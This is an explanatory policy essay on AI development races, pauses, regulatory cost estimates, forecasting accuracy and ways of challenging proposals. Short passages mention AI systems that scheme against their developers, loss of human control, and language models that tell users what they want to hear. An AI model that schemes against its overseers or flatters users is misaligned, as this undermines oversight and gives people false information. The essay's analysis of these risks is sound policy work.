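Many proposals would make developers report what their models can do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how such information could increase the danger. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The model also includes enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

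For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity and maximum ability | No team knows any abilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When both teams have full information, the stronger team takes just enough risk to make overtaking it pointless. Suppose enmity is 1 and the stronger team leads by 0.3. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win with a safety level just below 0.2, and would prefer that small chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.3, so that the rival could win only by building an AI that was certain to fail. The risk of disaster is then 70%, although the leader would have won with full precautions if its rival had not responded. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can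 take full precautions.

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but the order of the other two columns reverses. When enmity is low and small differences in safety decide the race, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only its own ability.

The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that public information was less dangerous than private information except in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. A closely related working paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains that competitors who discover they are far apart compete less, while those who discover they are close together may cut corners to win.

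A legislator who wants developers to report their models' abilities therefore needs to know how close the developers are to each other, and how much a small lead is worth, before relying on either result. Having developers report only to a regulator would avoid some of the problem, though they would still learn about each other from the products they release.

Changing what the winner gets may work better than hiding information. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model an agreement that the winner must give part of any enormous profit to good causes. If every team values those causes as much as its own success, a pledge of half the profit cuts enmity by half. The leader in the example above could then choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3. Bova and colleagues found that firms would often gain by joining, especially when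 the race was most dangerous. But every competitor has to sign, and the others have to believe that a winner rich enough to obstruct the courts would still pay.

### How much faster a race might be

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to quantify the effect of competition. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the engineering work of building AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each devote a fixed 5% of their computing power to safety research and choose how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three, but a developer that finishes earlier is more likely to win a large commercial prize.

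| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One holds back, the other two race | 0.06% and 35% | Differs by developer | 57% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
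| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

To explain these choices, Gan asks how much an extra month would have to reduce the danger before a developer would accept the delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which is the sum of each month's hazard and gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Under a common rule, the developers accept another month if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, which is the monthly cost of waiting for their profits. A developer that decides alone counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, so it requires a reduction three times as large, 0.75%. The race for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, bringing the total to about 8.3%, or 33 times the figure under a common rule.

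One developer's restraint achieves only 27% of what the common rule does. Its rivals slow down a little in this case, but Gan shows that rivals can also speed up. When one of three developers cuts its research slightly, the other two speed up if the prize is less than three times the value of the business each developer keeps even if it loses, and slow down if the prize is more than that. The main calculation sets the prize at exactly three times that value, which is the boundary between the two responses.

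The comparison of 18 months with 69 rests on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% chance that racing causes a catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, Gan's formulas give a common rule of about 48 months.

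A reviewer should also not treat 69 months as the best length for society. The common rule maximises the developers' final payoff, leaving out their income from customers before then, the benefits to those customers and any loss to outsiders. In the model, developers can therefore almost stop their research without losing any sales. The more useful result is that a rule binding every developer removes the reward for getting ahead, while one developer's promise leaves that reward in place for its rivals.

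Gan also finds that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they published every capability finding immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. In practice, publication comes late, leaves some research secret and helps foreign rivals. The only catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the calculation leaves out harm from criminals who could use the published findings.

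### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI.

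In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speed as before. The accord's audits could still make the race less dangerous by leading developers to do more safety work. If all three raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. They would offset part of the improvement by racing faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75%.

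When Gan made safety research more productive instead, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. This is risk compensation, but not a backfire. The accord would backfire only if developers or officials responded in a way the model omits, such as Congress dropping a stricter law because the companies had signed. Gan's calculation also cannot show whether the auditors will do their job well. A critic who says the accord does not change the speed of development is correct, but needs separate evidence to call it useless.

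### When slowing down adds danger

A slower race is not always safer. Delay gives researchers time to reduce the danger from training a more capable model, but it also prolongs exposure to the danger from models already in use.

Suppose the models in use carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each month and the next model carries a 10% chance in total. Waiting six months adds about 6 points of risk. If researchers use that time to halve the next model's risk, they save only 5 points, so waiting slightly raises the total risk. If the monthly risk is 0.5% instead, waiting adds only 3 points and is worthwhile. In Gan's model, when researchers learn nothing from the extra time, delay only adds exposure to the current models' risk.

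The effect of a pause also depends on its timing. Gan's equations imply that a one-month pause halfway along the model's scale of capability would lower cumulative hazard by about 0.05, while the same pause three-quarters of the way along would raise it by about 0.11. The systems in use are more dangerous by then, and the research has less future danger to remove. The exact figures depend on the assumed inputs, but the possibility that a late pause increases hazard matters for any proposal to wait until AI looks frightening before pausing. A pause that also takes dangerous models out of use would reduce exposure to them.

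### Racing in the laboratory

All of the models above assume that people respond to incentives in a calculated way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed real people, recruiting participants online and pairing them as rival companies. In each round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and also paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds.

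Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of game money, far more than anyone could earn from the rounds. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had made that choice, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of a setback.

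Neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions held. People in the 90% group did not choose unsafe development significantly less often than people in the 60% group, and a separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict how people would play. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was imitation. In an evenly matched race, the odds that someone who had just played safe would switch to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival played unsafe.

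The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just played safe, those further ahead tended to make safer choices, but the result was significant only when the analysis included each person's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). Among people who had just played unsafe while their rival played safe, the estimated relationship was slightly reversed. The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, which makes the patterns more likely to be flukes, so they need to be tested in a new experiment.

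The experiment also always included a rival, so it cannot show how much risk people would have taken without one. A setback harmed only the player who caused it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. In addition, 44% of the participants came from South Africa. Still, the imitation result gives some reason to think that other developers could copy a developer they see being careless. A rule that lets companies see each other's precautions might help, if those precautions are good.

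A rule could also punish unsafe development or reward safe development. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models a similar race mathematically and supports strong penalties when a technology is clearly dangerous. When the danger is low, effective penalties can suppress innovation that would have been worth the risk. Rewards are the safer choice when nobody yet knows how dangerous the technology is.

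### Whether a pause would backfire

Opponents of pausing the training of more capable AI often argue, as the AI researcher Nora Belrose did in 2023, that a pause would make AI more dangerous. One concern is that companies would keep buying chips during the pause and use them all when it ended, so AI would then advance rapidly.

Gan's equations can be used to test this. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, developers would therefore finish in about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause would delay them by only about five months. The probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 52%, because safety researchers would have had an extra year. If the developers' stock of chips stopped growing during the pause, the probability would fall to 40%, the figure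 Gan used to set how quickly safety research works. Stockpiling would therefore cancel about a third of the pause's benefit, but would not make the pause harmful.

The result depends on safety researchers learning as much during the pause as before it. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the best argument that they would learn less. Researchers may need more capable models, both to study, because findings about weaker models may not apply to them, and to use as assistants. If so, a pause would slow safety research too. A sponsor could reply by naming the safety work that researchers can do with existing models and how long it should take, and a pause is much harder to defend without such a plan.

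The other common objection is that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on. Gan's table, in which one developer's restraint reduced the danger, doesn't answer this objection because all three of its developers are equally careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it finishes first, and a careless one has a 30% chance. If the careful developer is 60% likely to finish first, the overall risk is 18%. If only the careful developer pauses, and its chance of finishing first falls to 40%, the risk rises to 22%. The pause would backfire unless the extra time also made the careless developer's AI safer, for example because the careful one published what it had learned.

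Between countries, the usual argument is that a rival will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this, although they accept many of the assumptions of people who want to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. As they describe those people's view, each country gets 3 units if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Under these assumptions, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

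They object that this leaves out much of the danger of racing, including war to stop a rival from getting AGI first and the loss of human control over AGI. Suppose the added danger from any race, even by one country, makes the outcome 3 units worse for both. A country that races alone now gets 1, while each still gets 3 if neither races. If the rival races, joining in gives −1 and holding back gives −3. Each country should therefore hold back if it thinks the rival is less than 50% likely to race, and race if it thinks the chance is higher.

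Given these numbers, whether racing is justified depends on what each country expects the other to do, and both countries can influence those expectations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against an opponent certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They recommend cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. Critics can reply that a promise to hold back is worthless unless the other side can check it, and that a country that wrongly trusts its rival gets the worst result.

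A short pause by one developer is poor evidence for either side. Computing power that doubles every six months grows by only about 5% in two weeks, so a two-week pause would leave little stockpile to observe, and a rival that releases a model soon afterwards may have already planned to. A longer pause would be more informative if, before it began, someone recorded the chip orders, release plans and safety research spending of each company, including those not taking part.

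### Whether a result survives a change of assumptions

A reviewer can start by changing one assumption at a time and seeing how far the answer moves. Gan did this for the claim that competition for the commercial prize explains most of the danger. Removing that competition closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. This share ranged from 69% to 96% as Gan varied the other assumptions one at a time, so it seems fairly stable.

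The 91% figure is much less stable when the order of the calculation changes. If each developer first has to count all the danger that its own research creates, then removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The two causes multiply each other's effects, so whichever one the analyst removes first seems more important. A sponsor who cites the 91% to support a rule against racing for market leadership should also give the 39%.

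The reviewer should then find where the model stops working. Gan found no strength of contest that would make developers devote half their computing power to capability research if the takeoff period was shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed was below about 12%. Someone who expects a takeoff that fast or a danger that small therefore cannot use the main calculation as it stands.

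Changing one assumption at a time can miss problems that appear when several are wrong together. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), tests rules against a baseline, nine cases that each change one feature of the technology, and three that combine several unfavourable changes. It then picks the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. A rule's regret in a given case is how much higher the risk is under that rule than under the best rule for that case. For example, if one rule gives a 10% risk in an easy case and 40% in a hard one, and another gives 20% and 25%, the first rule's largest regret is 15 points, in the hard case, and the second's is 10 points, in the easy case. The method would therefore choose the second rule, and it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the hard case is.

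Varying the inputs can't reveal a mistake in the structure of the model, so the reviewer also needs a model that somebody else built differently. For example, models disagree about whether adding developers increases the danger. In Gan's main calculation, two racing developers have a 53% chance of catastrophe, three have 75%, and four or five have 81%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams usually increased the danger, though not in some races where each team knew only its own ability. But in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found the opposite. In that model, the players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless.

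A sponsor who cites Gan's figures to support a licence meant to reduce the number of developers should therefore also explain why the AI industry resembles Gan's model more closely than Polborn's. The sponsor should also state what observation would show otherwise.

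## Estimating whether the proposal does more good than harm

To compare the good and bad effects on the list, a reviewer has to estimate how likely and how large each one is. Suppose a legislature is considering a rule requiring developers to have an outside laboratory test every large model before release. The rule is meant to prevent severe incidents, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a region's hospitals.

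### The procedure

1. State the counterfactual. Without the rule, the reviewer expects a 2% chance of a severe incident each year. This is a forecast for the years the rule would cover, so it may differ from last year's risk.
2. List the good and bad routes. The tests could lead developers to fix dangerous faults before release. They could also delay careful developers so much that customers and engineers move to less careful ones whom the rule doesn't reach.
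3. Put a probability and a size on each route. If work does not shift to less careful developers, the yearly chance of an incident falls to 1.5%. If it does, the chance rises to 3%. The reviewer thinks a shift is 20% likely.
4. Add them up. The expected risk is 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.8%, so the rule lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points.
5. Find the assumption that would change the sign. If q is the chance of a shift, the risk with the rule is 1.5% + (q × 1.5%), which equals 2% when q is one third. Above that, the rule backfires.

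The fifth step is often more useful than the total. Two legislators who put the chance of a shift at 10% and 30% can stop arguing about it, because the rule lowers the risk in both cases. If one of them says 50%, they have found the source of their disagreement and can look for evidence on it, perhaps using race models.

The one-third threshold holds only if the other numbers are right, so the reviewer should vary those too.

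| Changed assumption | Risk without the rule | Risk with the rule | Rule helps if the chance of a shift is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1.8% | 33% |
| The tests prevent half as many incidents (1.75% instead of 1.5%) | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Less careful developers are more dangerous than expected (5% instead of 3%) | 2% | 2.2% | 14% |
| Developers would have improved their own tests anyway | 1.7% | 1.8% | 13% |

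In the last row, the rule achieves what the reviewer predicted but still does harm, because the risk would have fallen further without it.

So far the calculation covers only the harm the rule is meant to reduce. Including side harms requires a common unit, usually money or lives. If a severe incident would do $50 billion of damage, lowering its yearly chance by 0.2 percentage points is worth $100 million a year. If the tests cost developers $60 million a year, the net gain is $40 million. With that cost included, the rule stops being worthwhile when the chance of a shift reaches about 25%.

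A common mistake is to count the same event twice. For example, "customers move abroad" and "careful developers lose business" may describe a single shift, in which case counting both makes the rule look worse than it is.

### How accurate cost estimates have been

The procedure is only as good as the numbers that go into it. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared regulators' cost estimates for 28 rules with the costs found in later studies. Most were American rules on pollution or workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

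Sometimes a rule did less harm than predicted because people adapted to it. In the 1999 version of the paper, Harrington and colleagues describe a proposed limit on a toxic chemical in cattle. Officials thought it would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers adapted once the limit was in place and destroyed three.

But rules often cost less than forecast because they reduced pollution or exposure by less than forecast. Steelmakers spent far less than expected on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many did not fully comply. Forecasts for a 1990 law on sulphur dioxide did not account for about two million tons of reductions that would have happened anyway, partly because of railway deregulation. In such cases the benefits are also smaller than forecast. For rules by the two main federal agencies, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution or exposure avoided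 were about as likely to be too low as too high.

A reviewer should therefore not halve an industry's expected costs without also questioning the expected benefits. The Cato Institute, a think tank that often opposes regulation, cites later reviews by the research group Resources for the Future. These reviews found that regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 of 22 rules or requirements by at least 25%. Six estimates were roughly accurate and six were too low.

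The 28 rules are also not a random sample, since Harrington and colleagues could use only rules that someone had studied afterward. They left out indirect costs such as discouraged investment and slower innovation, the costs that critics of AI rules worry about most.

Whether a cost estimate is too high or too low may depend on who would object to the error. Harrington and colleagues point out that governments usually underestimate the cost of things they buy, such as weapons and railways, where the agency and its contractors both want the project to go ahead. Regulated companies, by contrast, have a strong reason to object when an estimate of their costs is too low. If this explanation is right, the budget for a new AI testing agency is more likely to be too small, while the estimate of what developers will spend is more likely to be too large.

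### How published effects shrink

Estimates of benefits often come from small trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) checked how well such results hold up for nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder letter. In trials published in academic journals, a nudge increased the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, run by two American units that carry out nudges for government agencies, the average increase was 1.4 points.

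DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. In their 2020 working paper, they report that the typical academic trial had 484 people in each treatment group, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. A trial that small can reliably detect only effects of about six points or more. If the true effect is one point, a small trial will usually find nothing significant, and the researchers may never write it up. The few trials that do find a significant effect have, by luck, greatly overestimated it. The government units kept records of every trial, so their average did not have this bias. Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the nudges, since academics used more personal contact.

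People who knew the academic research made the same error when predicting the government results. The median forecast was 4 points, but people who ran nudges for a living came much closer, at 1.95 points.

Dividing every published effect by six would be a mistake, because a testing rule is a different kind of intervention from a reminder letter. But in the example above, a much smaller reduction would change the decision. If the expected cut in risk came from one encouraging pilot and the true effect is half as large, the rule has no net benefit.

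### How accurate forecasts about AI have been

A proposal's effects also depend on how quickly AI improves. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) entered a forecasting tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI tests.

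More recent forecasts have had the same problem. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader objected that 33% meant five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. In spring 2026, the institute asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours. The testing organisation METR reported a result of 3.1 hours before the survey ended, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

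Adding a fixed correction for faster progress would be risky, because some forecasts have overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of the project's staff ranked 16th and 41st out of 413 in an earlier survey. On the question where they did worst, they had expected faster progress than occurred. Participants in the 2022 tournament were also too optimistic about climate technology.

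In the tournament, the median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and individuals did no better than a formula that continued the current trend. A reviewer can therefore ask several people for each probability separately, take the median, and compare it with the trend. Feedback may also help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine learning researchers' forecasts improved by the second year, although superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

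None of these forecasts was about the effects of a rule. To estimate the chance that testing drives work to less careful developers, a reviewer has to predict what companies and foreign governments will decide, and there is no comparable record of how accurate such predictions are.

### One estimate of the AI Act's cost, many totals

People who start from the same number can reach very different totals. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. The research institute CEPS and two consultancies had estimated for the Commission that meeting these duties could add 17% to the cost of an AI system.

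*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, July 2021) claimed that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Benjamin Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank that Tech Monitor calls "pro-industry".

CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused its figures. It said he had probably applied the 17% to all investment in AI, although it had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. The full 17% also applies only to a company that does none of the required work already. Most companies, for example, check that their products are accurate whether or not the law requires it.

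If CEPS has reconstructed the calculation correctly, simple arithmetic shows how much the result depends on these two assumptions. The last column uses the illustrative assumption that companies already do half of what the law requires.

| Share of AI investment that is high-risk | Five-year cost if companies start from nothing | Five-year cost if they already do half the work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31 billion | €15.5 billion |
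| 35% | €10.9 billion | €5.4 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion | €2.3 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €1.6 billion |
| 5% | €1.6 billion | €0.8 billion |

The Commission expected the high-risk share to be between 5% and 15%. Mueller called its 10% assumption arbitrary and told Tech Monitor that the sectors the law named made up as much as 35% of the European economy. He also thought the share would grow over time because the definitions were vague and officials could extend the list. The Commission answered that the law covered particular uses within those sectors. In education, for instance, it would apply to software that grades students but not to software that plans the timetable. Even with a 35% share, the table gives a cost of about €11 billion, roughly a third of Mueller's headline figure.

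Mueller asked why a law was necessary if companies were already doing the work. A Commission spokesperson replied that people's safety and rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. Mueller's question matters more for an estimate, because work that companies would have done without the law is neither a cost nor a benefit of it. If officials leave that work out of the costs, they also have to leave it out of the benefits.

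The dispute over small companies' costs was similar. Mueller said one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. According to CEPS, he had probably added its highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to one year's maintenance, €71,400. Only a company with no such system would pay the full amount. Mueller suggested that the Commission reimburse companies if it believed they would have no such costs.

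CEPS was defending its own work, and Mueller's employer favours light regulation, so a reviewer should check either side's total before trusting it. CEPS conceded that other researchers could reasonably challenge its 10%. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* avoided the problem by estimating costs for individual organisations and leaving the total for later. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) acknowledges that Mueller's figure excludes the effects of investors staying away and entrepreneurs emigrating, so the figure isn't an upper limit on the harm. The Commission complained that the figure also omits the benefits of public trust.

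The €31 billion figure was still in use after the argument about it had ended. In March 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, used it in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, but her article gave the association's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year. That is €16.5 billion over five years, about half as much. Anyone who quotes a total should also give the share of systems it assumes, since the total means little without it.

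### The objection that nobody can know the sign

Even if an estimate of the AI Act's cost is wrong, people can still agree that the Act has a cost. A more basic objection is that for many AI safety measures, nobody can tell whether the overall effect is good or bad.

Holden Karnofsky thinks the odds that well-meant actions do good are worse than 51 to 49, and he expects them to get closer to even as people think of more considerations. His example in *Quotes* is research on detecting whether an AI system is scheming against its developer. The research might work, but it might also excite developers so much that they drop another approach that would have worked better. Even a good researcher could do net harm by annoying the wrong person at the wrong time. Karnofsky still works on AI safety and considers it valuable.

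Slightly favourable odds can justify acting when the stakes are high, but only if the possible harm is not much larger than the possible benefit. If a measure has a 51% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 49% chance of causing 1,000 deaths, it saves 20 lives on average. If the bad outcome would be 1,050 deaths instead, the measure causes about five more deaths than it prevents on average. When the odds are this close to even, a reviewer would need to know the size of each outcome to within a few per cent, and estimates of the effects of AI policy are much less precise than that.

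Anthony DiGiovanni, who compiled *Quotes*, doubts that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects of work to prevent an AI catastrophe precisely enough to judge the result positive or negative "without making an arbitrary call". A measure that avoids all the known harms may still have undiscovered harms and benefits.

Suppose the evidence about the testing rule shows only that the chance of a shift is between 10% and 50%. The risk with the rule is then between 1.65% and 2.25%, compared with 2% without it. A reviewer who settles on 30% will support the rule, and one who settles on 35% will oppose it, but the evidence doesn't favour either number. Karnofsky would still give odds here, however close to even. If DiGiovanni is right, any single figure would imply more knowledge than the reviewer has.

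### Replies to the objection

One reply is that a rough estimate is often enough. If the evidence puts the chance of a shift between 5% and 25%, the rule lowers the risk throughout that range, so nobody has to choose an exact number. The objection is strongest when the range includes the point where the rule goes from lowering the risk to raising it.

DiGiovanni's supporters can answer that the ends of the range are also matters of judgement, and that the calculation leaves out undiscovered effects. Ignoring those effects assumes that the unknown harms and benefits cancel out. A reviewer can't settle the matter by finding the best forecasters either, because in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks. Rough estimates are therefore more reliable for a rule's effects over the next two years than for its effect on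 the chance of human extinction.

A reviewer can also look for a version of the proposal that works under many assumptions. Suppose the legislature extends the testing rule to every model sold in the country, wherever its developer is based, and a shift to less careful developers would then raise the risk only to 1.9%. The rule would now lower the risk even if a shift were certain, so the reviewer would no longer need to estimate how likely a shift is to tell whether the rule lowers the risk.

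Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) recommends that rules with hard-to-predict costs give companies a choice of ways to comply and include escape hatches in case compliance costs much more than expected. For the testing rule, a legislature could approve several laboratories and let developers release a model under closer monitoring if no laboratory can test it within 60 days. The escape hatch also needs checking, because a developer could avoid testing by booking a laboratory it knows is full.

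Reversible measures are attractive for the same reason, but repealing a law does not always reverse its effects. A developer that moves abroad because of a two-year rule may not come back when the rule expires. Karnofsky's warning about giving governments powers they may never use also applies to a rule kept in reserve. A design that works against every harm on the list may still fail against a harm the list omits.

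The last reply is that doing nothing is also a choice, and rejecting the rule may have hidden effects too, such as encouraging developers to cut back the tests they already run. DiGiovanni's doubts therefore support opponents no more than sponsors. But this reply shows only that uncertainty is no reason to prefer inaction, so a sponsor still needs some other reason to act.

### What this means for someone who has to decide

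A legislator who accepts rough estimates would vote for the testing rule as first described, because 1.8% is lower than 2%. That legislator should also say in advance that evidence putting the chance of a shift above one in three would change the vote.

Someone who shares Karnofsky's view might vote the same way with much less confidence, expecting to be wrong almost half the time. That uncertainty is a reason to prefer a version of the rule that would do little damage if it failed, to do more to find out whether the rule does harm, and not to stake a whole career or a foundation's whole budget on one measure.

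If DiGiovanni is right, the legislator can't honestly cite a lower chance of catastrophe as a reason to vote either way. The decision would have to rest on something else, perhaps effects that people can estimate, such as what the tests cost and how many ordinary faults they find in the first year. Critics will object that this ignores the most important effects, but the legislator can answer that an effect can be very important without anyone knowing whether it is good or bad.

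Few decisions require choosing between these views at the start. The legislator can first check whether the range of plausible estimates includes the point where the proposal's harm begins to outweigh its good. For the testing rule, the chance of a shift is between 10% and 50%, which includes that point. The easiest next steps are to ask the developers' largest customers whether they would switch suppliers over a two-month delay, and to redraft the rule to cover imported models before the vote.

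## Having the proposal challenged before it is adopted

Every probability in an estimate like the one for the testing rule is somebody's judgement, so other people should check the estimate for mistakes before anyone adopts the proposal. The methods below can take from a few minutes to several months, and any of them can become a formality that people complete without changing the proposal.

| Method | Typical cost | Sign that it has become a ritual |
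|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite: one person argues against their own conclusion | Minutes | The arguments are too weak to convince anybody |
| Criticism from a language model | An hour, mostly spent checking the objections | The sponsor cites the model's approval in place of a person's |
| Premortem: a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why | One or two hours | The team files the list and leaves the plan as it was |
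| Impact statement: authors describe the possible harms of their own work | A paragraph or a page | Nobody with the power to send it back reads it |
| Review before funding | A page of writing for applicants, and much more time for expert reviewers | Every project passes, and applicants promise only to change their wording |
| Adversarial collaboration: opponents agree on what evidence would change their minds | Weeks | The sponsor picks a mild opponent |
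| Public consultation | Months | Officials know how many comments arrived but cannot name a change they made |

Researchers have mostly tested whether these methods change people's judgement, confidence or plans. That is much easier to test than whether the resulting policies do less harm.

### Considering the opposite

Suppose a legislator wants a law requiring AI developers to pay for a yearly outside audit of their safety tests. She is delighted with a small pilot in which auditors found many faults. To consider the opposite, she asks whether she would have trusted such a small pilot if the auditors had found nothing.

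*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this approach in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and one on how they check their impressions of someone's personality. In both, it corrected bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. It is therefore a plausible remedy for the biased reading of evidence found among policy professionals, although neither experiment involved policy decisions.

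Later research suggests that considering the opposite has modest effects. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports an experiment on choosing suppliers. Among people who began with a favourable figure, those who considered the opposite gave ratings about 0.3 standard deviations lower on some measures, with no detectable difference on others. They put their chance of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74% among those who had not done the exercise.

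A lower rating is also not necessarily more accurate. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes one explanation of the method, that people faced with two opposing possibilities simply settle somewhere between them. If the legislator is 90% sure that her law will help, the exercise might bring her down to 70%. That is an improvement if the evidence supports 60%, but not if it supports 95%.

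The exercise works better in writing, because a vague doubt is easy to dismiss. In a procedure from *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, people accept that the opposite might be true and then write at least three arguments for it. Asking for many more could be a mistake. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was always likely to happen. They asked people to list either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Those asked for ten found it hard and became more biased, presumably because they took the difficulty as a sign that few alternatives existed. A legislator who struggles to think of a tenth objection to her law could likewise conclude that it has few faults.

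### Asking a language model

A language model can list objections in seconds, without being held back by fear of offending the sponsor. The reviewer should give it the draft without saying who wrote it, since Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to repeat the answer a user wanted. It helps to ask for one kind of objection at a time, for example by asking how a developer's lawyer would comply as cheaply as possible. The reviewer then has to check each objection, because models invent facts.

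People do act on such criticism. In a randomised trial at ICLR, a large AI research conference, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) had language models comment on more than 20,000 peer reviews, pointing out vague remarks and misunderstandings. Twenty-seven percent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. Governments might also use models to search existing law. *Making Local Law Legible*, a Stanford policy brief by Bateyko, Mabene and colleagues (2026), is about using them to detect discrimination in local laws. But finding a known type of fault in a long text is easier than predicting how companies will evade a law that has not been passed.

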